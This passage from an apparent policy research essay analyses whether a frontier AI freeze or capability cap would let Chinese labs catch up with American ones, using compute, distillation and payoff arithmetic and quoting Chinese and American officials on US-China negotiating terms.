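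Chinese labs might not reach parity even then. If American methods were k times as efficient, American labs would reach the same level ln k ÷ ln g years earlier, where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. With k = 2 and g = 3, that is seven and a half months, about the same as the present lag. At a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, American labs would have a further advantage, because they could afford a run at the ceiling immediately. Even if both countries' methods were equally good, American labs would beat their old models after seven or eight months, and Chinese labs would match those old models about five months later.

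The times in the table are for new models trained from scratch. If a cap still allowed further post-training of existing models, Chinese labs could reach today's American level much sooner, since Moonshot improved Kimi K3 a lot by post-training it. But American labs could do the same, so the level to match would keep rising.

Chips would still matter wherever the ceiling leaves Chinese labs room to grow. If the November 2026 American rule on rented chips kept their largest runs at their present size, the time in the bottom row would rise from one year to two, unless an agreement relaxed the rule.

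### What could keep Chinese labs from drawing level

A student model usually ends up somewhat worse than its teacher. So far Chinese labs have made up for this by learning from models stronger than the ones they were trying to match. If the frontier were frozen, the best available teacher would be no better than the model they wanted to match. Imitation could close most of the gap, but they would need reinforcement learning and their own research to close the rest. That should be easiest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and a student model can surpass its teacher through trial and error. It would be harder in work that only a good judge can grade.

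American companies could also cut Chinese labs off from the models they learn from. Epoch AI notes that the companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In a freeze, a company that may not build a successor has more reason to guard its best model, but it also has idle chips and needs paying customers. The AI Futures Project suggests an American pause that leaves all compute for outside customers, which would keep existing models widely available.

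The American frontier is higher than released models suggest, because labs also have unreleased ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, and that OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days. If American delays were two to four months longer than Chinese ones, a lag of seven months would become nine to eleven. At half their present speed, Chinese labs would then need 18 to 22 months to catch up. They could not learn from the unreleased models or know how good they were, so they might think they had caught up when they had matched only the released ones. A capability cap would need auditors who could test internal models, if only to establish the level of the cap.

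#### Fewer experiments

A country with less compute can still produce one excellent model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares China to a manufacturer with fewer production lines, which can still make a flagship product but can make fewer units and try out fewer new products. Most of a lab's compute goes into experiments, so the shortage slows Chinese labs' search for better methods.

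Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this may make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. In this estimate, research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, because research does not divide neatly into experiments that can run at the same time.

Suppose Chinese labs had to find every improvement themselves and did so 1.9 times more slowly than the 3-fold rate implies. If their training runs stayed the same size, they would need four years to close a tenfold gap instead of 2.1. This estimate is too pessimistic as long as American researchers publish some of their work and Chinese labs can copy some of the rest. It becomes more realistic if the leading labs keep their methods secret.

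China could reduce the problem by pooling its chips, an objection Parrack also considers. By the higher estimate, China's AI chips together had about 1.6 times the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A single national project could not have used all of them, because Chinese companies need chips to serve their customers, but it might have run experiments on the scale of a leading American lab.

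#### Research with AI assistance

If a training cap didn't restrict research, better models alone might make American researchers about twice as productive as Chinese ones. If that gain multiplied with the advantage Parrack estimates from extra compute, they would be almost four times as fast. The two effects might partly overlap, because AI researchers need chips too.

Limiting training does little about this. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, postponing a pre-training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The project has therefore also proposed limits on research, which would affect a follower differently.

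*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable. It estimates that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. If the United States and China adopted the same percentage, both would do much less research, but the side with nine times the chips could still do nine times as much.

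Later, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compared such caps with two rules about which models researchers may use. A lag requires them to use models of a certain age, and a freeze forbids them to use any model above a certain capability.

If all researchers had to use models at least nine months old, the Americans would keep their head start, because their models of that age would still be better than the Chinese ones. If the rule applied only to American companies, it would favour China, because Chinese researchers could use their newest models, which are about as good as American models from seven months ago. If a freeze applied to both countries, their researchers would get equal help from AI once Chinese models reached the permitted level, and the Americans' only remaining advantage would be having more chips.

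#### A ban on research

A ban on research into better algorithms would be the hardest obstacle. In the formula, g would fall towards 1. If training runs could not grow either, ln(g × h) would fall towards zero and the catch-up time would grow without limit. Even if some progress continued despite the ban and g was 1.2, a tenfold gap would take more than 12 years to close without larger training runs.

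Chinese labs could still make some one-off gains by distilling American models as far as the limits on post-training allowed and by adopting approved methods they had not used before. If distillation narrowed a tenfold gap by a factor of three and the methods narrowed it by another factor of two, the gap would shrink to 1.7-fold and stay there. A gap of that size might be hard to notice in everyday use.

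Inspection could unintentionally spread knowledge. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A raised this problem with the proposal to place each country's officials in the other's labs. If anyone then discovered an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know it, and each could run it in secret. Chinese and American labs might then have equally good methods, even though the agreement was meant to prevent new ones.

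### Equal models, unequal numbers

Parity means that both countries have equally capable models. It doesn't mean that they can use them equally. RAND predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, which turned out to be too early, but its main argument concerns what happens after that. It asks readers to think of running copies of a model as employees. Their number depends on how many chips a country has:

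number of copies = compute available for running models ÷ compute needed per copy.

RAND estimated that the United States had roughly ten times as much compute as China in 2025, although its own chart shows 77% of world compute for the United States and 12% for China, a ratio closer to six to one. Parrack uses a ratio of nine to one for 2026. If both sides had the same model, American companies and government agencies could run about six to ten copies for each Chinese one.

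Parrack argues that the advantage could be larger still. If China's compute is counted as 1 and America's as 9, spending 0.5 each on research would leave China with 0.5 for running models and the United States with 8.5, or 17 times as much. The advantage would also change if one side's model needed more compute for the same work. China, for example, would get less useful work out of each chip with Kimi K3 than with a leaner model of equal ability.

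The number of AI copies a country can run matters more for some purposes than for others. Handling an economy's programming, paperwork and drug research would take millions. So would defending every important program by searching it for flaws, and Parrack notes that the United States could field several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. But an attacker may need only one flaw, which a modest number of copies could find, so for attacks it would matter a good deal if China matched American models, even with far fewer chips.

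The supply of chips would also determine who moved ahead if the agreement ended. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international slowdown could leave a lot of compute that nobody is using to develop better models, and that AI could then advance extremely fast once the agreement dissolved. Countries with equal models might not stay equal for long unless the agreement had also evened out their supply of chips.

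The table gives rough times from the end of 2026, assuming that the compute needed falls about threefold a year where research continues.

| Limit | Time for Chinese labs to match today's best American models | What happens afterwards | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on compute per training run, research free | 1 to 5 years with new models, depending on the ceiling; sooner if labs may improve existing ones | American labs may already have passed the old level, and the frontier moves again | Experiments, possibly methods, and numbers of copies |
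| Joint cap on capability | About 1 to 2 years | Both sides stop at the ceiling while the agreement holds | Numbers of copies |
| Halt on frontier training and on research into better algorithms | Possibly never, though distillation and known methods could close much of the gap | The remaining gap persists | Models and numbers of copies |
| Slowdown by the United States alone, here a complete halt | About 6 months to a year, longer if unreleased models are far ahead | Chinese labs advance the frontier unless China stops too or the United States resumes | Numbers of copies, still in America's favour at first |

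## Whether catching up would make a pause attractive to China

If Chinese labs could reach a frozen frontier within a year or two, a freeze might look like a gift to Beijing. That conclusion needs several more assumptions. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A freeze would let Chinese labs reach parity with American ones.
2. China's leaders care about their position relative to the United States, and not only about how good their own AI is.
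3. Without a freeze, China would stay behind or fall further back.
4. The progress China would give up is worth less to it than the position it would gain.

Whether Chinese labs would catch up during a pause depends on its terms. They would probably reach parity under a joint cap on capability, might under a cap on training compute, and might never if research stopped too.

It is also in tension with the third premise. To reach parity, Chinese labs must be able to close the last of the gap without a stronger model to learn from. But labs that can do this might also overtake the American labs without a freeze, in which case China would have less need of one. The argument therefore works only if Chinese labs are able to catch up with a frozen frontier but not to overtake an advancing one. There is such a range of ability, since it is easier to repeat what someone else has done than to go beyond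 it, but it may be narrow.

### What Chinese leaders say they want

The best evidence for the second premise is a study session on AI that the Politburo, the top leadership of the Communist Party, held on 25 April 2025. According to the official summary, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, Xi Jinping said that China's AI had made a leap overall but was still weak in basic theory and key core technologies. He said China had to "face up to the gap and redouble its efforts" (正视差距、加倍努力). It needed to make breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, and to master high-end chips and basic software, in order to "seize the first opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势).

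Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a US Senate subcommittee that this was a "rare admission of vulnerability" by a leadership trying to "catch up and surpass us". Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, was asking the senators for strict chip controls, and quoted Xi on the gap but not on the leap. The summary still supports the main point, that Xi treated AI as a contest in which China is behind and should get ahead. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in the introduction to its translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), describes the aim as "achieving superiority".

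A freeze offers China equality, which is less than the goal in the slogan. But the slogan is meant to give party officials a direction, and we can't tell from it which compromises the leaders would accept.

The Five-Year Plan adopted in March 2026 has a similar tone. It promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a world leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Martin Chorzempa, one of the specialists commenting in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and notes the plan's talk of "fierce international competition". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence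 (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, though the plan only proposes to "explore" it.

Outside observers disagree about where Beijing wants to be ahead. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it is content to trail in models for now. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in 2025, divides the race into chips, models and applications, and says that China has a "fast follow" plan:

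- spend about ten years catching up in chip production
- accept models that are one to two years behind in the meantime, with the help of smuggled chips and stolen technology
- win on applications, by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the Americans do.

Alexander bases this mostly on private conversations. He infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, an American lead of one or two years would alarm them. The lag in models has since turned out to be shorter than the plan supposedly allows for.

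On this account, Beijing would lose little from a freeze, which would remove the American advantage in models while competition over applications continued. But leaders who don't mind being a year behind have little reason to accept inspectors and limits on their own labs for the sake of parity. The account is also hard to reconcile with the case for Plan A, which Alexander later helped to write and which assumes that Beijing would want a tie.

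Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that China treats frontier research and deployment as two halves of one strategy, rather than putting applications first. Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, traces the goal of general AI from a 2017 national plan, through a state-backed AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020, to the government's "AI+" programme of August 2025. Johnson also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

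Wu's remark shows what Alibaba's leadership thinks, but it is weaker evidence about the Party. Alexander concedes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, is an exception. Several of the state documents Johnson cites are about using general-purpose models in industry, which fits Alexander's account as well as Johnson's. It seems safe to say that Beijing cares about its relative position in AI as a whole, but it is much less clear how much it would give up to be level in frontier models specifically.

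### Three futures without a freeze

The appeal of a freeze to China also depends on what it expects to happen without one. The simplest expectation is that Chinese models will stay six to eight months behind in general capability, as they have since early 2025.

The lag could also widen because of AI-assisted research, the November 2026 rule on rented chips and better American safeguards against distillation. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap may already be growing, a notable admission because his company sells models.

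How fast the lag might widen depends a good deal on US chip controls. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about twice as much if Nvidia could sell its advanced chips to China. Looser controls could therefore greatly improve China's position without requiring its labs to pause any work.

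In the third future, China overtakes the United States. Chhabra, who argued that the United States should prevent this, gives a good summary of why it might happen. China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Its grid has 80 to 100% more capacity than it needs at peak times, compared with about 15% in American regions. It also trains far more scientists and engineers, so compute is the only important input in which it is well behind.

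China's chip shortage is severe. Chhabra says the best American-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and their production is probably about a hundred times as large. If Chinese chip production needs ten years to catch up, any overtaking would probably happen in the 2030s, unless a Chinese lab finds a much better method sooner.

Chinese analysts sound confident in public. Ma Jihua, who follows the technology industry, told the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, that China's progress "will not be constrained by the US" (Chen Qingrui, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Anyone who believes this should reject the third premise and see little point in a freeze. But experts speaking to a party newspaper are unlikely to predict that China will lose, and Xi spoke more soberly about the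 gap.

### What parity would have to be worth

A simple arithmetic example shows why the fourth premise is weakest when the lag is steady. It leaves out deployment policy, the stability of the regime and military motives, all of which would matter in a real decision.

Suppose that Chinese labs start 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they were on average in early 2026, and that without a cap the frontier would rise by 14 points a year for five years. Under a joint cap at today's American level, Chinese labs would gain 8 points and catch up. Without the cap, and with a steady lag, they would gain 70 points and still be 8 behind. The cap would therefore close the 8-point gap but leave Chinese labs 62 points below the level they would otherwise have reached.

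Suppose Beijing values each point of China's own progress at 1 and each point of lead over the United States at *w*. The lead is negative if China is behind.

payoff = own progress + *w* × lead

The freeze is worth 8, and the steady lag is worth 70 − 8*w*. Beijing should therefore prefer the freeze only if *w* is above 7.75, that is, if it values one point of relative position as much as nearly eight points of progress.

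The result changes if the lag widens. If China gains only 50 points in the five years and ends up 28 behind, the freeze is better for any *w* above 1.5, and the table sets *w* at 5. If China instead gains 86 points and finishes 8 ahead, no positive *w* makes the freeze better.

| What happens | China's progress over five years | China's lead at the end | Payoff with *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cap at today's American level | 8 | 0 | 8 |
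| No freeze, steady lag | 70 | −8 | 30 |
| No freeze, widening lag | 50 | −28 | −90 |
| No freeze, China overtakes | 86 | +8 | 126 |

Beijing does not know which future it will get, so it has to weight each one by its probability. The freeze is better for Beijing whenever the weighted average payoff without it is below 8.

| Steady lag | Widening lag | China overtakes | Average payoff without a freeze | Better for China |
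|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 15.6 | No freeze |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | −8.4 | Freeze |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.2 | Freeze |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 10.8 | No freeze |

If the chance of overtaking is held at 10%, the preference for or against a freeze reverses when the chance of a widening lag passes about 26%. Two Chinese officials who agreed on everything else could disagree about a freeze because one took the November chip rule more seriously.

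The result depends on the weight as much as on the probabilities. At *w* = 1, China does better without a freeze in all three futures. A weight of 5 or more makes sense mainly for someone who thinks a small lead could become decisive, for instance because the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others. If Alexander is right that Chinese leaders don't believe this, their *w* is low and the argument fails for them.

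China could prefer a freeze because of the danger of AI rather than its rivalry with America. Suppose that unrestricted progress carries a 5% chance of a disaster in which China would lose 300 points, and that a freeze would remove this risk. The average without a freeze, in the first row of the table, then falls by 15 points, from 15.6 to 0.6. China now does better with a freeze, although nothing about the race has changed.

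Chinese leaders have begun to talk about such dangers. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) said that AI must always remain under human control and that countries should keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi had not been known to mention this risk specifically for AI before, but she doubts that the speech shows concern about misaligned AI in the sense that safety researchers mean. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime.

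A government can address many of these worries with domestic rules, so they are only weak evidence that Beijing would halt frontier development. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, thinks officials saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as the models approached the frontier. If so, China will become more willing to discuss limits as it has less catching up left to do.

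### The follower's free ride

American companies pay for the failed experiments, and Chinese labs get part of the benefit without sharing the cost. A freeze would end this advantage for Chinese labs.

In *America First*, a unilateral slowdown looks safer because China depends on American progress. That dependence also gives Beijing a reason to want the Americans to keep going. In the example above, China gains 70 points of progress by following at a steady lag, and much of that progress would cost it little.

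This objection is strong if China mainly wants better AI for its economy. It is weaker if China wants to stop being second, because a free rider never gets in front. Depending on American discoveries also makes China less likely to overtake the US, and the possibility of overtaking accounts for most of the value of refusing a freeze.

Chinese labs' ability to follow the American frontier also depends on American tolerance, which is running out. Chhabra describes distillation as a way to "freeload" on American investment. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate, and the US government has since restricted chip rentals. If such measures work, they make the status quo worse for China and a freeze relatively better. If they work badly, as several have so far, Chinese labs can carry on as before.

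### Second place or an equal ceiling

Unlike a joint cap on capability, a halt on training and research would leave much of the existing gap in place. In the example, a halt that fixed China 8 points behind would give it no progress and a payoff of −40, which is worse than a steady lag and far worse than an equal ceiling. With a 10% chance of overtaking, Beijing should accept such a halt only if it thought the chance of a widening lag was above about 66%. Beijing might therefore welcome a cap but reject a halt, even if both stopped the American frontier on the same day.

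Some supporters of a pause conclude that China would accept the same ceiling as America but never a lower one, partly because of its history. Official accounts of modern China begin with a century in which technologically stronger powers humiliated the country, and the Party presents catching up as one of its main achievements. These supporters argue that leaders with that outlook would not sign a treaty that made them permanently inferior, especially in a technology where they expect to catch up anyway.

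Some evidence for the refusal comes from China. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". That principle would rule out a halt that kept the Americans ahead, but it doesn't show that Xin, or anyone in government, would accept the same ceiling for both countries.

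Xi's warning against "new historical injustices" in AI was about poorer countries' access to the technology, not about a pause, though *America First* treats it as a difficulty for a treaty with the United States. In his July speech, the phrase comes at the end of a sentence about helping countries of the Global South build up their AI capacity and narrowing the digital divide, and the summary published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has it in the same place. Another line of the speech, in which Xi opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", is more relevant to a pause. It sounds like a complaint about American chip controls and could apply just as well to a one-sided freeze.

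The nuclear arms race offers a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their strategic missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This suggests rivals find it easier to stop when they are level. But the Soviets had reached parity before the treaty, by building missiles, whereas under a capability cap the leader would have to wait while the follower caught up.

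China would do better still if the United States stopped alone. If Chinese labs then advanced at half the frontier's usual speed, they would gain 35 points in five years and finish 27 points ahead. China's payoff in the example would be 170, compared with 8 under the joint cap. As long as Beijing thinks the United States might slow down without a deal, it has reason not to commit to one. The analysts in the Chinese press, at least, don't expect the United States to slow down unilaterally.

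### Waiting for better chips

A state that expects to win later has reason to wait, which can make a freeze more or less attractive to China. If China's leaders expect to match American chip production in about ten years, and think nothing decisive will happen before then, they do not need an agreement. They can follow American labs cheaply, concentrate on applications and compete for the lead once they have the chips.

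If China's leaders fear that an American company will build superintelligence before China catches up, they should want to delay the race until China is stronger. Plan A would postpone superintelligence from 2029 to 2040, about as long as China is supposed to need to catch up in chips. Leaders who are confident that China will catch up in the 2030s therefore have a reason to seek a freeze if they believe in superintelligence, and to refuse one if they doubt it.

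The believers would have to examine the terms. China would come out of the freeze stronger if it could keep building chip factories in the meantime. It would gain much less if the agreement also limited the number of chips, or if the United States kept adding far more chips than China did. A permanent ceiling would rule out the later victory. The five-year example doesn't account for these differences because it assigns no value to each country's position when the race resumes.

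### How China has answered the pacing proposals

The first official reply to Amodei's September essay came two days after it was published. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo was milder the next day, calling for safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control" and saying that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum.

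Chinese analysts were more hostile. In another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Ma Jihua said that American companies want to prevent competitors from closing the gap. He did not expect any of them to slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Outside China, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (The News International, *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

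These reactions are weak evidence of how China would view an equal freeze, because Amodei had not proposed one. He promised that his plan would preserve the American lead, and he paired it with tighter chip controls. A government that cares about its relative position would reject such a plan even if it would accept parity.

China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, sounded more open after Xi's visit to the United States in September. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue during the visit, planned another round for November and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xie said the countries should be "catching up with one another" and should "jointly install guardrails and brakes". His call for brakes is the closest any of these officials came to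 endorsing a slowdown, but he may only have meant the ability to stop a dangerous system.

Senior Chinese scientists were firmer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to a South China Morning Post report recounted in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, with strict safety rules like those airlines follow. But Gao allowed for restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Advocates of a freeze worry about much the same systems, so the two sides may disagree less than Gao's slogan suggests, at least if such systems are close to being built.

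On 8 December a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say yes or no in her reply, which Zhang (2026) reports in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*. She said that China had noted the remarks, that countries should improve their measures against loss of control in good time, and that China supported discussions at the United Nations and similar forums.

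A government could have given that answer whether it opposed any slowdown, was waiting for better terms, or had not made up its mind. None of the officials or scholars quoted here said that a freeze would help China catch up, and none discussed a fixed limit on capabilities that Chinese labs could reach. Their statements are good evidence that Beijing would refuse a pause that kept it second. The claim that it would welcome an enforced pause that left the two countries level is still an inference, drawn mostly by Americans.

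## Why the United States might refuse, and what terms could change that

The terms that would make a freeze attractive to Beijing are the ones that would hurt Washington most. Under a joint cap on capability, Chinese labs would reach the American level while American labs made no progress. The five-year example from the previous section gives a rough idea of the loss. In that example, a country gets one point for each point it gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and five for each point of lead over the other country.

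| What happens | America's progress over five years | America's lead at the end | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint cap at today's American level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No freeze, steady lag | 70 | 8 | 110 |
| No freeze, widening lag | 70 | 28 | 210 |
| No freeze, China overtakes | 70 | −8 | 30 |

The United States does better without the cap in every row, even the one in which China overtakes it. Its leaders have no reason to sign unless they think unrestricted progress is dangerous.

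American companies would also lose money. If people could download a Chinese model as good as any closed one, and nothing better was on the way, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to charge a premium. Chinese critics have noticed this commercial interest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

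In September, few people in power in Washington were considering giving up the lead. Asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump said the United States was "leading China in AI" and should keep it that way, Chen reported in the Global Times. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge under a moratorium, according to Qi, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI labs accountable but also to stay ahead of China. Leavy (2026) criticized even Amodei's plan, which is meant to preserve the lead, in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

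### What changed in Anthropic's position

In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two futures. In the one Anthropic wants, the government stops chip smuggling, keeps Chinese labs out of foreign data centres and punishes distillation. This leaves American models 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and an advance as large as Mythos Preview reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. In the other future, Chinese labs are nearly level with American ones, and companies in both countries release models without proper testing because they are afraid to wait.

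Anthropic gives safety as one reason for wanting the lead. By its count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which testers used a common trick for getting past refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. Little evidence supports this. The two governments held talks on AI in September 2026, when the American lead was well under a year, and the Soviet Union agreed to limit its missiles only after it had roughly caught up.

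ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the idea of a short, decisive window. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic's date was 2028. A delay of a year or two doesn't refute the forecast. But if the United States must hold its lead until a decisive date, and that date keeps moving, the United States will never have a good time to negotiate the lead away.

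In May, Anthropic wanted the lead so that democracies could build the most powerful AI first and set the rules. By September, Amodei was proposing to use some of it to slow down. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, Amodei's limit was that companies in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead.

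Amodei's views on chips did not change. In the September essay, he asked Washington to block sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In November he still favoured "holding the line on export controls", though he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for AI incidents. So he had changed his mind about how fast the leader should go, but he still wanted the United States to lead. In December he reportedly said he could support a verifiable global freeze, but it is unclear whether he would accept one that let Chinese labs catch up.

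### How much time a lead buys

The AI Futures Project also treats the lead as room to slow down. If the United States were 8 points ahead and cut its pace from 14 points a year to 7, while Chinese labs continued at 14, its lead would last about 14 months.

lead lasts 8 ÷ (14 − 7) ≈ 1.14 years, or about 14 months

In those 14 months the frontier rises by 8 points, which would have taken seven months at full speed. The slowdown therefore delays the frontier by seven months, the same as the Chinese labs' lag at the start. A gentler slowdown would last longer but cause the same delay, as long as Chinese labs kept up their pace.

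Chinese labs might not keep up their pace, because they would have less to learn from American labs, as the AI Futures Project points out. If their pace fell to 10 points a year in the example, the lead would last 32 months and buy 16 months.

The risk of theft is another reason to slow down. American companies can't yet reliably keep out hackers working for a foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing capabilities while quickly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when such systems arrive. If Chinese dominance looked imminent, American companies could speed up again.

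On this view, a larger lead is useful because it allows a longer slowdown. The 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic wants would give the United States at least that much extra time. But slowing down uses up the lead. Once the labs are level, the United States can't slow down further without falling behind, and the two countries are in the close race that Anthropic fears. Lifland, who thinks many years of slowdown are needed, concludes that the United States probably has to reach an agreement with China.

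### Chip controls as leverage

Some supporters of export controls see them as a way to get that agreement, because they think a country that is losing a race has more reason to call it off. They would keep the controls until China signs and relax them as part of the deal, just as states disarm under a treaty and not before it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. It recommends that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling", or deliberate measures to slow Chinese AI, to bring about a mutual deal.

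The leverage argument is plausible. In the earlier example, Beijing should prefer a joint cap once it sees more than about a one-in-four chance that its lag will widen, and chip controls raise that chance. The pressure is also unlikely to ease soon. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

But the controls give China a reason to sign only if signing would get them lifted. Amodei's essays offer China no relief from them in return for slowing down. Congress might not allow any either, since the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. If Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they only give it a reason to build its own chips.

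Chinese officials and state media describe the controls as an attempt to hold China down. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

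Such statements would be useful to Beijing whether or not it was willing to make a deal. A private remark may reveal more. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken over ten years to reach nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who thinks this way may see an arms-control treaty as a step towards defeat.

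Pressure could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it still could.

Opponents of the controls say that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China and that trust is what's missing. Supporters answer that imposing the controls has already damaged diplomatic relations, so lifting them now would give away the US advantage and win back little trust. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. But self-interest will lead to a deal only if each side expects the other to keep its promises.

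The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* favours pressure but does not expect it to produce limits on AI. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans, but the paper considers Beijing far less likely to accept constraints on its AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union reached no substantive nuclear agreements until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them both, and Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience.

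Even controls that work perfectly can bring about a deal only if American leaders want one enough to trade away the advantage they created. A two-year lead would give China a stronger reason to sign than a seven-month lead, but it would also give the United States more to lose by signing. A written offer would test both governments better than general pressure does, because it would have to name the limits China must accept and the restrictions the United States would lift in return.

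### Terms that could narrow the conflict

Negotiators have more to trade than a single ceiling on capability.

| Term | What the United States gets | What China gets | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling on capability | Assurance that China will not pass it | Parity in models | The United States gives up its lead in models |
| Ceiling that rises on a schedule | Further progress and a lead that shrinks slowly | Further progress, and parity later | If the ceiling rises too fast, China never catches up |
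| Limit on total compute | Less danger of a sudden race if the deal collapses | A smaller disadvantage in chips, if the limit binds the United States first | Equal totals would idle most American chips |
| Protection of existing models against copying | Less theft and distillation | Little, unless it gets lawful access in return | Catching up takes longer |
| Shared research | A view into Chinese labs | American methods | The United States gives up its secrets |

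An equal ceiling could be set above today's American level. If it were 10 points higher, American labs would reach it in about nine months at their usual pace. Chinese labs would have 18 points to cover, so they would reach it seven months after the Americans at the same pace, or 22 months after them at half that pace. The United States would keep a lead for a while and China would eventually reach parity, but both would stop at a more dangerous level.

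A ceiling that rises every year lets negotiators choose how quickly the gap closes. If American labs stay at the ceiling, then

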